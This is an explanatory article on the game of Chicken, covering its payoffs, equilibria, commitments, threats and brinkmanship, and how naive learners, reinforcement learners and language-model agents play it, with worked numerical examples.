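# How Learning Agents Behave in the Game of Chicken: Commitment, Threats and Comparison with People

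## The game of Chicken and the agents that play it

Chicken is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road, and each can swerve or keep going. If only one swerves, the other wins, and the one who swerved is called a "chicken", slang for a coward. If both swerve, neither wins and neither is much worse off. If both keep going, they crash, which is the worst result for both.

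The same structure arises whenever two parties want something that only one can have in full, and fighting over it would do more harm than the prize is worth. Biologists study it as hawk-dove, in which two animals contest food or territory and each can escalate (hawk) or back off (dove). The game is also called snowdrift, after a story in which a drift blocks the road between two stranded drivers. Each would prefer that the other dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to Chicken, and political scientists have applied the game to the Cuban missile crisis. In all these settings, each player either yields or stands firm, and a collision means that both stand firm.

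### The payoffs

Game theorists strip the story down to four payoffs. T is what a player gets for standing firm against someone who yields, R what each gets when both yield, S what a player gets for yielding to someone who stands firm, and P what each gets in a collision. (The letters stand for temptation, reward, sucker's payoff and punishment.) A game is Chicken when T > R > S > P. Any four numbers in that order will do. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, a study of learning agents that can predict each other's moves, used 40, 30, 0 and −30. Call the drivers Anna and Ben, and put Anna's payoff first in each cell:

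| | Ben yields | Ben stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna yields** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Anna stands firm** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Two differences in this table matter most. A player who stands firm instead of yielding gains 10 (T − R) if the opponent yields, but loses 30 (S − P) if the opponent also stands firm.

### Best replies and the two obvious equilibria

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action by the other player. If Ben yields, Anna gets 40 for standing firm and 30 for yielding, so her best reply is to stand firm. If Ben stands firm, she gets −30 for standing firm and 0 for yielding, so her best reply is to yield. Each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's action.

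A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither player randomizes. Anna stands firm and Ben yields in one, and they swap roles in the other. Mutual yielding and a collision are not equilibria, because either driver could gain 10 by standing firm when both yield, or 30 by yielding when both stand firm.

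The payoffs in the table don't determine which of the two equilibria will occur, and Anna and Ben prefer different ones. The reference article *Game Theory* splits the definition of Nash equilibrium into two conditions: each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. In Chicken, the second condition tends to fail. Anna and Ben can both reason without error and still crash because each expects the other to yield.

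### How this differs from the prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on cooperation between learning agents concerns a similar game, the prisoner's dilemma, and its lessons are easy to misapply to Chicken. In the usual story, police hold two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the payoff ordering as T > R > P > S, where confessing corresponds to standing firm in Chicken. Chicken's ordering differs only in that S ranks above P.

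Hutter's table for the prisoner's dilemma differs from the one above only in P, which is 10 instead of −30. If Ben stands firm, Anna now gets 10 for standing firm and 0 for yielding. If Ben yields, she still gets 40 for standing firm and 30 for yielding. Standing firm gives her more in either case, so it dominates yielding. The only equilibrium is for both players to stand firm and get 10 each, although they would get 30 each if both yielded.

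A player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can therefore choose using only their own payoffs, without predicting the other's move. In Chicken the best move depends on that prediction, so each player can gain by influencing what the other expects. If Anna can convince Ben that she will stand firm, he yields and she collects 40. In the prisoner's dilemma the same announcement would get her nothing, since he was going to stand firm anyway. Always standing firm is the dominant choice in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it produces a collision whenever two agents with that habit meet.

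### The mixed equilibrium

Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose Ben stands firm with probability q. If Anna yields, she expects 30(1 − q). If she stands firm, she expects 40(1 − q) − 30q. The two are equal when 10(1 − q) = 30q. In letters:

q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)) = 10 / (10 + 30) = 1/4

This is the break-even probability, the chance of the opponent standing firm at which yielding and standing firm have the same expected payoff. Anna should stand firm if she thinks Ben will do so with probability below 1/4, and yield if she thinks the probability is higher. At exactly 1/4 she is indifferent, so she loses nothing by randomising. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers stand firm with probability 1/4, and each strategy is a best reply to the other.

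With these strategies, out of every 16 rounds, both drivers yield in 9 on average, one of them wins in 6, and they collide in 1. Each driver's expected payoff is 22.5 per round, which is more than the 20 they would average by taking turns to win but well below the 30 they would each get by both yielding.

Players who follow the mixed equilibrium exactly will still collide occasionally, so a collision does not prove that anyone made a mistake. How often an agent stands firm is also hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, gave their snowdrift game payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The order is the same as Hutter's, but the break-even probability is 2/3, and players at the mixed equilibrium would collide in four rounds out of nine. An agent that stands firm half the time would be reckless under Hutter's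 payoffs but rather timid under these. The payoffs in the simulations of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) put the equilibrium at nine-tenths.

Oddly, the formula implies that a worse crash raises both players' expected payoffs. If the crash is ten times worse, with P at −300, the break-even probability drops to 1/31. Collisions then happen in only one round in 961, and each player's expected payoff rises from 22.5 to about 29. Real learners may or may not become cautious enough to benefit, and they might have to crash a few times to learn that caution.

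The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. At the break-even point, Anna loses nothing by standing firm 30% of the time instead of 25%. But if she does, Ben's best reply is to yield every time, and her best reply to that is to stand firm every time. A small accidental shift in either direction can push the pair towards one of the two pure equilibria.

### Commitments, threats and credibility

Players can try to settle who gives way before the cars meet. One way is to make a commitment, in which a player removes its own option to yield later or attaches a penalty to yielding. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who knows about the bet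 can take $16,000 or lose the sale. In Chicken, a driver can commit by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching.

A threat is a declared intention to harm the other party unless it complies. For example, a union may say it will call a costly strike unless the employer raises the wage by a few cents. The strike would hurt the union's members too, and the union hopes the threat alone will win the raise. Schelling observed that a party making this kind of threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the other party refuses or afterwards.

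A commitment or threat is credible when the other party has reason to expect its maker to carry it out. In Schelling's example, a private motorist who threatens to sue after an accident may well drop the matter, but an insurance company has to keep up its reputation for the next accident, so its threat is more credible.

Announcing "I won't swerve" doesn't bind a driver or change the payoffs. If Anna announces it and Ben stands firm anyway, she still prefers swerving, for 0, to crashing, for −30, and Ben can work that out. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. They may still influence people or programs, but the payoff table doesn't show how much, so that has to be measured.

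### Three kinds of learning agent

A learning agent is a program whose choices change with experience. Researchers have studied three kinds in games like Chicken: simple adaptive rules, deep reinforcement learners and language models. The three kinds differ in which part of the program changes.

Simple adaptive rules store only a few numbers. The simplest stores only its own probability of standing firm and has no model of its opponent. After each round, it adjusts that probability slightly in the direction that would raise its expected payoff. With Hutter's payoffs, the gain from a small increase is proportional to 10 − 40q, where q is the opponent's probability of standing firm. The rule therefore raises its probability of standing firm when q is below the break-even value of 1/4 and lowers it when q is above.

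An agent like this is a naive learner, meaning that it improves its own payoff while treating the opponent's behaviour as fixed. This assumption conveniently turns the game into an ordinary single-player problem, but it is false in most cases of interest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that the reduction is exact when the other agents stay the same and fails precisely when they are learning too. When two naive learners play Chicken, the behaviour each is adapting to changes because the other is also adapting.

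Deep reinforcement learners replace the handful of numbers with a neural network, which takes in whatever the agent observes and outputs a probability for each available move. After a period of play, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) so that moves that led to high reward become more likely. These agents can learn in simulated worlds that have no single "yield" action, where giving way is a series of small movements that one agent has to discover and the other has to recognise. They can still be naive, despite the larger network. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes agents' frequent treatment of each other as static parts of the environment as a core difficulty of the field.

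Language models are trained on an enormous body of text before they play Chicken. The experimenter describes the game in words and asks for a move. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including two versions of Chicken. Each prompt contained the rules, the payoffs and an account of every earlier round, and ended with a request for the next choice. Affonso labelled the options with neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F, so that the names of the choices would not influence the answer. Lorè and colleagues showed their models the payoffs but left out the name of the game. These precautions are sensible, but a model that has read about Chicken may well recognise the payoffs.

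In most tests of this sort, the model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it can adapt only through the growing history in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) defines it formally for tasks with rewards, where a model with frozen parameters can behave differently from one episode to the next because the record of past attempts and rewards has changed. When a new game starts with an empty record, the model loses whatever it learned in the last one. Some designs avoid this loss by saving written reflections and feeding them back in later, but *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) points out that this still doesn't change the weights.

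The experimenter decides what the model can learn from. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compares records of only an agent's own past actions with records that also include other agents' actions. A Chicken player that sees only its own moves, without its payoffs, cannot estimate how often its opponent stands firm. Prompts can also supply ideas that a naive learner lacks. One prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes the line "Players may adapt their strategies as they play more rounds."

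The amount of experience also differs. Hutter's learners took 1,000 update steps, while most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, which give little evidence about an opponent. An opponent who stands firm half the time, twice the break-even rate in Hutter's table, will stand firm three times or fewer in about one ten-round game in six, and could then be mistaken for one close to the break-even rate. A language model's play in a short game probably depends more on its training than on what it learns about the other player.

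Language models usually play with fixed weights, but Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one during play. They used reinforcement learning to adjust a small set of weights added to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, as the model played repeated Chicken in episodes of 20 rounds. In their baseline, the prompt held only a description of the game and the two players' most recent moves, so the model, like a deep reinforcement learner, had to store anything it learned over a longer stretch in its weights.

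## Theory: when refusing to yield avoids a collision

Once Anna has thrown her steering wheel out of the window, she can no longer swerve. Ben gets 0 for yielding and −30 for standing firm, so he yields, Anna gets 40, and nobody crashes. At the mixed equilibrium, they would have crashed in one round out of 16 on average. One driver's refusal to yield can make a collision less likely, as long as the other driver can still swerve.

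Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained the tactic with a doctrine from accident law, the "last clear chance". Two parties on course for an accident may lose the ability to prevent it at different moments, and the one who loses it last decides whether the accident happens. A driver who speeds up until she can no longer stop leaves that decision to the other driver, who has to yield if he realises what she has done.

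### What a commitment needs

Anna's commitment works only if Ben sees it before he chooses. Suppose she throws out her steering wheel without Ben seeing, and he goes on standing firm a quarter of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. Anna gets 40 in three rounds out of four and −30 in the other, so she still averages 22.5. Ben's average falls from 22.5 to −7.5, and collisions become four times as common.

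He also has to believe Anna's commitment, though he needn't be certain of it. He should yield once he thinks the chance that Anna will stand firm is above 1/4, the break-even point. If he doubts her and stands firm himself, she gives way if she was bluffing, but they collide if she wasn't. Seeming reasonable can make a threat less believable. In Schelling's example, a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

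Anna's commitment must be impossible, or at least expensive, to undo. Crashing leaves her 30 worse off than yielding to a firm opponent, so if a bet fines her 20 for yielding, she would still rather swerve and pay. The fine has to exceed 30. Even then, she can escape if the person who holds the bet will release her. Schelling noticed this weakness in his own example, in which a house buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. An opponent who expects Anna to find a way out will hold firm, and she will usually yield.

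The same difficulty arises with commitments made by software. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) distinguished devices secured by cryptographic proof from those that monitor agents and penalise defection. Most devices in use at the time were of the second kind, which works poorly when breaking a commitment occasionally brings a very large gain. Human supervisors can also undo a commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents.

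Even a perfectly visible and irreversible commitment fails if Ben has already thrown out his own steering wheel, because neither driver can then swerve. Schelling thought the best defence against an expected threat was to carry out the act it would forbid, or commit to it, before the threat arrived. Being unreachable when the threat is delivered doesn't help if the person making it is already bound to carry it out.

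Finally, Ben has to respond to incentives. A threat of mutual destruction won't deter someone who can't understand it, or a leader who can't control the people he represents. Schelling also made an exception for a seller so enraged by the buyer's trick that they would withhold the house out of spite. A learning algorithm can fail this condition because its update rule responds too slowly or not at all. It then keeps standing firm as if committed, and Anna's commitment leads to a crash.

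### When both players try to commit

Anna and Ben have the same reason to commit, so a model in which only one can commit is incomplete. Suppose that each may try to commit before the race, and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability c. A successful commitment is visible, believed and irreversible. If exactly one driver succeeds, the other yields. If both succeed, they crash. If neither succeeds, they play the mixed equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 22.5 each.

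Assume that Ben tries. Anna's own attempt makes a difference only when it holds. With probability c, Ben's attempt holds too, and she gets −30 instead of the 0 she would have had by yielding, a loss of 30. With probability 1 − c, Ben's attempt fails, and she gets 40 instead of 22.5, a gain of 17.5. Trying pays if

17.5(1 − c) > 30c, or c < 17.5/47.5 ≈ 0.37.

If Ben doesn't try, Anna gains 17.5 whenever her attempt holds and loses nothing when it fails, so she should always try. Her expected payoffs for two values of c are:

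| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anna tries | 27.75 | 36.5 |
| Neither tries | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Only Ben tries | 15.75 | 4.5 |
| Both try | 16.7 | −11.9 |

At c = 0.3, Anna does better by trying to commit whatever Ben does, and vice versa. Both therefore try, and each ends up with 16.7 instead of the 22.5 they would get if neither tried. The choice of whether to try is a prisoner's dilemma, although the underlying game is still Chicken. Both attempts hold 9% of the time (c²), which causes a collision. Occasional crashes when neither attempt holds bring the collision rate to 12%, nearly double what it would be if nobody could commit.

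At c = 0.8 the order of the payoffs is different, and choosing whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken. In one equilibrium Anna tries to commit and Ben doesn't. They then crash only once in 80 rounds, so commitment works very well. In another, Ben tries and Anna doesn't, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two will occur. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise. Each driver tries with probability 0.37/c and so ends up bound 37% of the time, whatever the value of c. Both are bound in about 14% of rounds, and each has an expected payoff of only 14.2.

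Better commitment technology can therefore make collisions more frequent, as it does when c rises from about 0.06 to 0.37. Above 0.37, better technology helps a great deal if something settles which driver may commit, but otherwise it may not help at all. The 0.37 threshold also depends on what happens without commitments. If uncommitted drivers could count on both yielding and getting 30 each, a successful commitment would gain only 10, and the threshold would fall to 1/4.

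### The same problem in bargaining

Economists have reached similar results for negotiators who try to commit to demands. In Crawford's 1982 model, each negotiator can back down at a cost that only they know. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that disagreement is possible in this model, and that when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some chance of it. Weak commitments can lead to disagreement because each side tries to commit, since the other's attempt will probably fail. The column for c = 0.3 shows the same pattern.

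Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, modeled two negotiators who can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. In the pure equilibria, one negotiator takes the whole surplus. In the only symmetric equilibrium, they are highly likely to fail to agree, even though both are rational and know the size of the surplus.

The corresponding figure for Anna and Ben was only 14%, because a collision is worse for them than yielding, which gives them some reason not to try to commit. A negotiator who concedes the entire surplus gets nothing, the same as in a deadlock, and so has little reason to hold back. In the formula above, the loss of 30 shrinks almost to zero and the threshold rises almost to 1. Both sides then try to commit whenever attempts can fail at all, and deadlock follows with probability c². *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* attributes a result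 of this kind to Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 article: incompatible attempts may be unavoidable when negotiators can commit only beforehand and can't be sure of succeeding.

Some later models are less pessimistic. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) lets commitments decay at random. The two sides begin with incompatible offers, wait until one side's commitment lapses, and then agree. Faster decay makes the terms more equal. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, negotiators who are familiar with each other agree immediately. How far these results apply to Chicken depends on whether the drivers can wait for a commitment to decay. They can if they are stuck at a snowdrift, losing time until one of them starts digging, but not if they are racing towards each other.

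### Commitment races

When commitments are reliable, it helps to commit first. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. The first person to attach them to an offer wins, and the bargaining is over. If the same people have to bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible positions. Someone known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can deter them from committing.

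*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the term "commitment race" for the rush to commit before others make incompatible commitments. In writing about AI, committing "first" often refers less to timing than to what an agent knew when it committed. An agent that can predict its opponent's commitment is already in Ben's position, facing a driver who has thrown the steering wheel out of the window. An agent that commits before thinking about its opponent can't be influenced in this way. Committing early therefore gives it bargaining power, but that is also when it knows least and is most likely to commit to something foolish. For instance, two systems might each resolve to punish unfair demands and discover only later that they disagree about what is fair.

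An agent can also win by interfering with the other side's messages. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to move first, perhaps by flooding a network so that the mediator never receives anyone else's commitment.

It is unclear how serious the problem would be for very capable systems. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist influence of this kind by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent, but the post's author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the method can prevent a disaster if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly. That would be useful, but it wouldn't end the race. A compulsory waiting period, during which both sides could inspect and withdraw their commitments, would prevent some accidental collisions, but the two sides would still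 have to settle who withdraws, which is itself a game of Chicken.

### Threatening a chance of disaster

A player who can't credibly threaten a certain crash may still be able to threaten a risk of one. This tactic, called brinkmanship, involves creating a danger that neither side fully controls and leaving the other side to end it by giving way. Schelling discusses this kind of threat in *The Strategy of Conflict*, in a chapter titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance".

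Suppose Anna fits a device to her car. If Ben stands firm, the device locks her steering with probability r and they crash. Otherwise she swerves. Ben's expected payoff is 40(1 − r) − 30r if he stands firm and 0 if he yields, so he should yield if r is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the crash is worth −300 instead of −30, a risk of 12% is enough. Anna's expected loss from a failed threat is then 36, compared with 300 if the crash were certain, so it is much easier to believe that she would run the risk.

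A smaller demand can work with a smaller risk of a crash. If Anna wants only that both drivers swerve, and will swerve if Ben does, he gets 30 for complying. On the standard table, a risk above 1/7 is then enough to make swerving Ben's better choice. When the crash is worth −300, about 3% is enough.

Anna must not be able to switch the device off, because Ben knows she would want to at the last moment. The danger must therefore be real, and some confrontations will end in a crash that nobody chose. Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, because carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. This doesn't remove the danger, since ten steps that each carry a 5% chance of disaster together carry about a 40% chance. The other side can also advance in steps too small to trigger a response.

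### Reputation in repeated play

In a series of games, a player can commit through its reputation instead of its steering wheel. Suppose Anna meets a new opponent each round and everyone can see her record. Crashing into an opponent who won't yield leaves her 30 worse off than yielding. If all later opponents yielded after seeing a single crash, she would get 40 in each round instead of 22.5, and two more rounds would make up for the loss. If the series continues after each round with probability d, the crash is worth it when 17.5d/(1 − d) > 30, or when d is above about 0.63. This calculation favors crashing, since one crash may not convince everybody.

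The value of a reputation also depends on who is watching. In Schelling's example, a union that negotiates with many employers can point to the other deals that a concession would endanger. This makes its position easier to believe than that of an employer with one plant and one union, which has no other deals to protect. Both the original demand and the final outcome have to be public for this to work. If the same two parties meet repeatedly, each builds a reputation with the other.

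Reputation is most likely to prevent collisions when it matters visibly more to one side. When it matters equally to both, each has a reason to accept a crash now in the hope of winning later, and they may crash many times before either gives up. Lecture notes on bargaining from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list strikes, lawsuits and wars among their examples of costly failure to agree. Schelling advised giving an opponent who is ready to concede an excuse, by showing that the concession is consistent with what the opponent said earlier. The opponent can then yield without losing its reputation for firmness.

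### Shared signals and taking turns

The simplest way to avoid a collision is to use something outside the game to settle who yields. Anna and Ben could agree that whoever loses a public coin toss will swerve. Neither could then gain by breaking the agreement, because the loser would crash by going straight and the winner would give up 10 by swerving. Taking turns would work for the same reason, although they would first have to agree on who swerves first.

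Either arrangement gives each driver a slightly lower average payoff than the mixed equilibrium, but that result depends on these particular payoffs. With the snowdrift payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Lorè and colleagues used, each player averages 3 per round by taking turns and only about 1.7 in the mixed equilibrium.

A private signal can do better. Suppose a mediator draws one of three recommendations and tells each driver only their own part:

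| Recommendation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both yield | 60% |
| Anna stands firm, Ben yields | 20% |
| Ben stands firm, Anna yields | 20% |

If the mediator tells Anna to stand firm, she knows Ben has been told to yield, so she gets 40 by obeying and 30 by disobeying. If the mediator tells her to yield, there is a 3/4 chance that Ben has also been told to yield (0.6 out of 0.8) and a 1/4 chance that he has been told to stand firm. Yielding gives her 30 × 3/4 = 22.5. Standing firm gives her 40 × 3/4 − 30 × 1/4, which is also 22.5. She can't gain by disobeying, and neither can Ben. If both obey, they never collide, and each expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 26.

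Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a way of drawing recommendations so that no player can gain by departing from their own if the others follow theirs. With the payoffs in this table, a collision-free scheme that treats the drivers alike can recommend mutual yielding at most 60% of the time. At 80%, a driver told to yield would know that the other was very likely to yield too, and would stand firm. At 60%, a driver told to yield would do equally well by standing firm, which makes the scheme a little precarious if the drivers make mistakes. Recommending mutual yielding half the time, and each one-sided outcome a quarter of the time, gives the drivers a definite reason to obey, and the average payoff is still 25.

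The scheme depends on secrecy, because Anna would stand firm if she could see that both instructions were to yield. It also depends on a mediator who doesn't exploit or sell the information. Sun and colleagues describe mediators in blockchain markets who see other agents' planned transactions and place their own just before or after them for profit. They also warn that agents could bribe a mediator to misreport facts about them, and that no single agent could prove the cheating.

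### Commitments that depend on the other side

Anna's discarded steering wheel is an unconditional commitment. With a conditional commitment, a player's move depends on what the other player commits to. For example, both drivers could submit programs that play for them, and Anna's could yield if Ben has submitted the same program and stand firm otherwise. Ben then gets 30 if he submits the same program, 0 if he submits a different program that yields, and −30 if he submits one that stands firm, so he submits the same program. Both drivers yield and get 30 each, an outcome they couldn't sustain in a single ordinary round or with the mediator.

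The threat in the second half of the program makes this work, but it also makes the program dangerous. The players crash if Ben submits a program with the same purpose but slightly different wording, or if he has already committed to standing firm.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied a gentler form of commitment with reinforcement learners. In each round, every agent proposes its own action, sees all the proposals, and accepts or rejects the combined plan. The plan is binding only if everyone accepts it; otherwise, all agents choose freely. Each agent learns partly by estimating how its proposals affect whether the others accept. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation nearly every time, while agents trained independently without the mechanism ended in mutual defection. In another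 game, where any gain for one agent was a loss for the other, the agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several steps at once.

Chicken would be a harder test of this mechanism. The games in these experiments have a dominant action, so the agents can roughly predict what will happen if the plan fails. Chicken has no dominant action, so Ben's choice depends on what he expects after a failed plan. If he expects the mixed equilibrium, he should accept mutual yielding, since 30 is better than 22.5. If he expects Anna to back down, he should refuse and take 40. The mechanism also doesn't let an agent bind itself alone before the proposals begin, and binding oneself this way is what causes the trouble in a commitment race.

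*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could make binding commitments using existing human devices, such as escrow payments and legal contracts, or new ones designed for them. But devices that enforce promises tend to enforce threats too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

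In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) formalized this problem for irrevocable programs that can respond to one another's contents. In their simplest example, one player holds a coin and the other can trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the holder keeps the coin because the threat is empty. If the second player can first submit a program that triggers annihilation unless the holder gives up the coin, the holder does so. They also compared two escrow schemes designed for the same purpose and found that only one was immune to such commitments. In the other, a seller could use such a program to force a buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that had arrived, and so lose the deposit.

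### Is it safest to ignore all threats?

This seems to reward whoever is most willing to make threats, and one response is to ignore threats and commitments entirely. If Anna knows that Ben never gives way to them, she has no reason to throw out her steering wheel. Schelling agreed that genuine obstinacy or disbelief may be an excellent defence, provided the other side recognises it before making the threat. If the other side commits without recognising it, both lose.

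If ignoring commitments means never yielding, Ben and a copy of himself would crash every time and get −30 each. More generally, if a fraction x of Ben's opponents never yield and the rest always yield to him, his expected payoff is 40 − 70x. This is better than the mixed equilibrium only when x is below a quarter, and it is negative when x is above four-sevenths.

Ignoring a commitment could also mean playing exactly as if the other side had never made it. Ben would then still stand firm a quarter of the time, even against a driver with no steering wheel. Anna would average 22.5 by committing, no more than she would get without committing. If Ben stood firm 30% of the time against committed drivers, she would average 19, so committing would leave her worse off. Two players with this policy do reasonably well together. Neither has a reason to commit, so they stay at the mixed equilibrium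 and crash in one round out of 16 on average.

Under this milder policy, Ben stands firm a quarter of the time against someone who has committed anyway, which gives him an average of −7.5, compared with 0 if he always yielded. He will be tempted to yield once he sees the missing wheel, so he has to be committed to the policy, and Anna has to know that he is.

The case for ignoring threats is stronger when the threatener could have left the other party alone. If two companies both refuse to pay extortionists, neither gains by trying to extort the other, and nothing bad happens. A principal might also give its agent a surrogate goal, so that any threats target something the principal can lose without much harm. In Chicken, however, Anna and Ben are on the same narrow road whether or not anyone makes a threat, and refusing to be intimidated doesn't settle who should swerve.

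Even a sound policy of resistance can provoke an attack if the opponent commits first. In a story by Landis and Schwartzbach, an incoming British prime minister must write a secret letter telling submarine commanders whether to retaliate if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Spies report that the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would now bring on the strike it was meant to deter. The policy could have deterred the enemy only if it had been in place, and the enemy had known about it, before the enemy issued its orders.

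## Simple learners and stubborn opponents

A learner that adapts slowly, or not at all, can act as if it were committed, and simulations show when this helps it. Researchers ran most of the simulations described below between 2001 and 2014. The programs are outdated, but they are small enough that a reader can trace exactly why one side gives way.

### Two naive learners

Let x be Anna's probability of standing firm and y Ben's. Her expected gain from standing firm is again 10 − 40y, so as a naive learner she hardens when y is below 1/4 and softens when it is above. If Ben is a naive learner too, each update moves both of them a small step in the direction of their own gain:

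new x = x + η(10 − 40y)

new y = y + η(10 − 40x)

The step size η (eta) is the learning speed, and each probability stops at 0 or 1.

Suppose Anna starts at 0.30 and Ben at 0.20, with η at 0.001. The gain from standing firm is 2 for Anna and −2 for Ben, so she moves up to 0.302 and he moves down to 0.198. Both now have slightly more reason to keep moving the same way, and their distances from 1/4 grow by 4% with every update.

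| Updates | Anna stands firm | Ben stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 92 | 1 | 0 |

The pair end in the equilibrium where Anna always stands firm and Ben always yields. The chance of a collision falls throughout, from 6% to zero. Anna wins only because she started a little firmer. If they started exactly level, both would drift towards standing firm with probability 1/4 and stay there, but real learners estimate their gains from a few noisy rounds, so chance soon makes one firmer than the other.

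### When learning slowly helps

Suppose Ben learns four times as fast as Anna, with η at 0.004 for him and 0.001 for her, and both start at 0.5. Each faces an opponent who stands firm far too often, so both soften. After seven updates Ben has dropped just below 1/4, while Anna is still at 0.46. Anna therefore begins to harden, while Ben keeps softening because she still stands firm too often. After 14 updates he never stands firm again, so the faster learner loses.

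If both start with a 0.1 probability of standing firm, each faces an opponent who nearly always yields, so both become more likely to stand firm. After seven updates, Ben's probability has passed 1/4, while Anna's has only reached 0.12. From then on, Anna becomes more likely to yield and Ben ends up always standing firm, so this time the faster learner wins.

For small steps, an exact rule determines the winner. Each driver's score is their starting value minus 1/4, divided by the square root of their learning speed, and the driver with the higher score wins. If Ben learns four times as fast as Anna, his distance from 1/4 counts half as much as hers. Anna then wins if she starts above 0.35 when Ben starts at 0.45, or above 0.20 when he starts at 0.15.

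At the extreme, a driver may not learn at all and stand firm at a fixed rate. Such a driver will beat any naive learner if it stands firm more than a quarter of the time, and lose to any naive learner if it does so less often.

Evolutionary biologists call the advantage of evolving slowly the Red King effect. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) models how two species divide the benefits of a mutualism, a relationship that helps both. In the model, the slower-evolving species is likely to get more than its share, and population structure magnifies its advantage. This is the opposite of the Red Queen theory, in which coevolution favours rapid evolution. The Red King effect resembles the race from 0.5, in which the fast side adapts to the slow one before the slow one has moved.

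*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) describes a model in which the advantage moved from the slower species to the faster one, and back, when the model included a reward mechanism or the species differed in payoffs or in numbers of cooperative partners. For Anna and Ben, changing the starting point is enough to move the advantage from one to the other.

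### One population or two

Biologists usually study hawk-dove in populations where each animal has a fixed habit and the more successful habit spreads. The results carry over to individual learners to some extent. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) note in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* that earlier theorists had linked a simple form of reinforcement learning to the replicator dynamics, the standard equations for how a habit spreads according to its payoff.

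Suppose all the drivers belong to one population and meet at random, and a share p of them stand firm. Under the replicator dynamics, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(10 − 40p). The population therefore settles at the break-even point of 1/4 and returns there if disturbed, whereas two separate learners would move away from the same mixture after even a slight disturbance.

The mixture is unstable again with two populations, such as northbound and southbound drivers, where each driver meets only drivers from the other population. If northbound drivers are slightly firmer, southbound drivers do better by yielding, which raises the northbound drivers' payoff from being firm. Eventually one side is always firm and the other always yields. Collisions stop, but the average payoff per driver is 20, compared with 22.5 in the single population, and the firm side gets all of it.

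The direction of travel tells each driver who should yield, as the coin toss did in the previous section. Drivers in the single population have no such label, and neither does an agent that trains against an exact copy of itself, with one shared set of numbers for both seats. Unless the agent can tell which seat it occupies, its x and y are always equal, and a naive learner will settle at 1/4 and keep colliding in one round out of 16.

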